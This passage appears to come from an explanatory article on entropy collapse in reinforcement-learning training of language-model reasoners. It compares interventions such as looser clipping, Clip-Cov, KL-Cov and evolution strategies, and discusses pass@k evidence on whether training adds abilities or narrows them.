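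Verma had similar trouble with the second and third versions of his search agent. He argues that no constant bonus can work throughout training because the pressure toward collapse changes. One alternative is to adjust the bonus during training to keep entropy above a chosen minimum. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) includes this method in its comparison.

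*Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) adds an entropy term to each token's advantage and reports better reasoning than with an ordinary entropy bonus. However, *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) finds that adjusting advantages this way often fails to prevent entropy collapse. The adjustment strengthens learning most on tokens that already have high entropy, making entropy changes larger and harder to control.

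Developers can also loosen GRPO's upper clipping limit, typically from 1.2 to 1.28, so that each batch can raise the probability of rare tokens further. Xu and colleagues found that the updates blocked by the upper limit would usually have raised entropy. Loosening the lower limit lowers entropy, according to *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which tested both true and random rewards.

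Looser upper clipping seems to delay the problem more than solve it. Verma's fourth version used it and still collapsed, but later. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) reports that looser clipping prevented entropy collapse in Qwen3-8B, but performance still stalled. Luo and colleagues point out that it also does little when training uses only one update per batch.

A higher sampling temperature makes unlikely tokens more common when the model writes its training responses. If two options have probabilities of 99 and 1 percent, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 increases the rarer one to about 4.5 percent. The chance that it appears at least once in a group of eight samples then rises from 7.7 to 31 percent. But Hwang and Hwang find that in self-consistency training, the model collapses at any temperature, and temperature changes only the speed. Training still rewards the extra samples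 for agreeing with the majority.

### Changing the update for selected tokens

A few tokens account for much of the fall in entropy. At the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, Cui and colleagues found an average covariance of 0.003 per token, but the top 0.02 percent of tokens averaged 5.65. They proposed two methods that act only on such tokens. Clip-Cov leaves a random selection of high-covariance tokens out of the update, and KL-Cov penalizes changes to the tokens with the highest covariance. Their average scores on seven mathematics tests were:

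| Training method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| GRPO with looser upper clipping | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

After ordinary GRPO's entropy had leveled off, KL-Cov's entropy was more than ten times as high. On the larger model, KL-Cov scored 6.4 points higher than GRPO, but about two thirds of that advantage came from two competition tests with only 30 problems each.

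Verma's fifth version combined Clip-Cov with looser clipping. Its entropy swung up and down, then fell slowly from about 0.73 toward 0.64 by step 750. Over the last 250 of those steps, accuracy rose by 5.6 points on one question set and 8.4 points on another. These gains are weak evidence of improvement because each set had only about 36 questions, which gives a margin of error of roughly 16 points.

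Xu and colleagues rescale all the updates in a batch instead. If the updates that lower entropy have a combined effect of 3 and those that raise it have a combined effect of 1, their method multiplies the first group by 0.5 and the second by 1.5, so both effects become 1.5 and cancel. They report more stable entropy and better results on six mathematics tests than the other methods they tried.

Only when entropy drops below a target do Luo and colleagues give more weight to rare tokens in successful responses and, in one version, less weight to rare tokens in failed ones. Their 7-billion-parameter models trained stably for more than 5,000 steps. On two competition tests, the method scored 4 to 8 percent higher on average than competing methods.

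Researchers reported most of these gains for methods they had designed themselves. In a comparison by another team, Yu, Li and Wu's *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Clip-Cov fell from 60.8 percent accuracy on MATH-500 at step 3,600 to 0.2 percent at step 4,000. Its responses had grown until they hit the length limit, and only 1 percent still gave a final answer in the required box. Once nearly every response failed, most groups of sampled responses provided no signal for recovery. This was a single run, so it doesn't show how often the method fails.

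### Learning from altered copies or other models

Evolution strategies search for better models by changing the parameters directly. The method makes many copies of a model, adds a different random change to each, and scores their answers. It then moves the original in the direction of the changes that did well:

new parameters = old parameters + α × average of (zᵢ × εᵢ)

Here εᵢ is the random change to copy i, zᵢ is that copy's score relative to the others, and α sets the size of the step.

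Copies with different strengths are more likely than identical ones to find a correct answer between them. If two copies solve a question with probabilities 0.1 and 0.5, at least one succeeds 55 percent of the time. At least one of two samples from a single model with the same average, 0.3, would succeed 51 percent of the time.

*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared evolution strategies with GRPO using the same amount of computing. After training on grade-school mathematics, one model's entropy fell substantially under GRPO but changed little under evolution strategies. Evolution strategies raised average single-attempt accuracy less than GRPO did, but gave a higher average chance of at least one success in 16 or 32 attempts. The researchers also tried to combine these advantages by splitting the training between the two methods,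 in either order.

Answers from another model can supply approaches that the learner almost never tries. If a developer adds one correct answer from another model to a group of seven failed attempts by the learner, the group contains a success no matter how unlikely the learner was to produce it. However, this adds only approaches that the other model uses.

There is limited evidence on how training on outside answers affects the variety of a model's own answers. Cui and colleagues say only that training with off-policy data has produced different entropy patterns. Verma cites a report from the Qwen team about a related method, in which a teacher model supplies token probabilities for answers the learner has written. The method reached a leading mathematics score with about a tenth of the computing that reinforcement learning needed, but this result does not show how varied the learner's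 answers remained.

### Which variety matters

A model can lose entropy without losing anything useful. Suppose it solves a problem by algebra or geometry and has four ways of wording each solution, with all eight responses equally likely. Its entropy is ln 8, or 2.08. If it keeps only one wording for each method, entropy falls to 0.69, but it still uses both methods. If it instead stops using geometry and keeps all four wordings for algebra, it loses a method, yet entropy falls only to 1.39.

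Yu and colleagues separate these cases by dividing the entropy of complete responses into three parts:

H(response) = H(outcome) + p × H(response, if correct) + (1 − p) × H(response, if wrong)

Here p is the probability of a correct response, and H(outcome) measures uncertainty about whether the response will be correct. Entropy can fall because the model makes fewer kinds of mistakes, which is usually good. The variety among correct responses can then be divided into differences in strategy and differences in wording within the same strategy.

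Researchers trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters using six methods and found no consistent relation between entropy and accuracy. One method, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero early in training, but its models still solved 61 and 71 percent of the MATH-500 problems. Among the 3-billion-parameter models, the one trained with Clip-Cov had one of the lowest final entropies and the best average accuracy on five tests. Failed responses also had higher token entropy than successful ones, so keeping entropy high may partly preserve mistakes.

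These results don't directly contradict Cui and colleagues' curve, which describes training when nobody intervenes, because Yu and colleagues compared different training methods. In their tests, the covariance relation also correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall between successive checkpoints in 95.5 percent of cases, excluding the failed run. Developers can't use the relation to determine whether the variety being lost is useful.

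Every trained model for which Yu and colleagues could report a result used a narrower range of correct strategies than before training. Models that kept more strategies tended to solve more problems when given many attempts, though the researchers treat this link as exploratory. They ran each method only once at each model size.

### New abilities or a narrower choice

Researchers test for narrowing by giving a model several attempts at each question. The measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of k responses is correct. Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k for large k, as in this example with two questions:

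| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving question 1 per attempt | 60% | 95% |
| Chance of solving question 2 per attempt | 5% | 0.1% |
| Average pass@1 | 33% | 48% |
| Average pass@64 | 98% | 53% |

A user who asks once is better off with the trained model. Someone who can check many answers would do better with the original.

According to Yu and colleagues, a 2025 study by Yue and others found that training with verifiable rewards mostly makes models better at finding solutions they could already reach, and can reduce the number of problems they solve when given many attempts. Verma agrees that reinforcement learning sharpens a model's abilities without expanding them. Ba and colleagues' results also support this view, since after training on grade-school mathematics, the GRPO model had a lower pass@16 and pass@32 than the model it started from in 15 of 18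 comparisons.

A lower pass@k can also mean that the model guesses less. Ba and colleagues' tests included GPQA, a set of four-choice science questions. Random guessing has a 99 percent chance of giving the correct answer at least once in 16 attempts. A model that always gives the same wrong answer would score lower than one that guesses, even if it had lost no ability to reason. Open-ended problems and checks of the model's reasoning give stronger evidence about that ability.

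Whether training gives a model new abilities depends partly on what counts as new. A softmax policy gives every possible response some probability, so training never creates a solution from nothing. But if a model solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts before training and half the time afterwards, training has made the solution available in practice. A test with 64 attempts would almost certainly have missed it before training. Training could in principle reach such a solution in stages, as a learner opens a combination lock, if each success makes the next step easier to reach. The limited number of samples makes this hard when the first success is that rare.

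Cui and colleagues accept that a model whose entropy runs out has a predictable ceiling, but they attribute the ceiling to the way language models lose entropy, not to an inherent limit of reinforcement learning. The evolution-strategy results offer some support, because that method used the same kind of reward and still raised average pass@32 above the original model's. However, it also raised pass@1 less, so it may have narrowed the model's behavior less because it changed that behavior less overall. Comparing the two methods at equal pass@1 would help separate these explanations.
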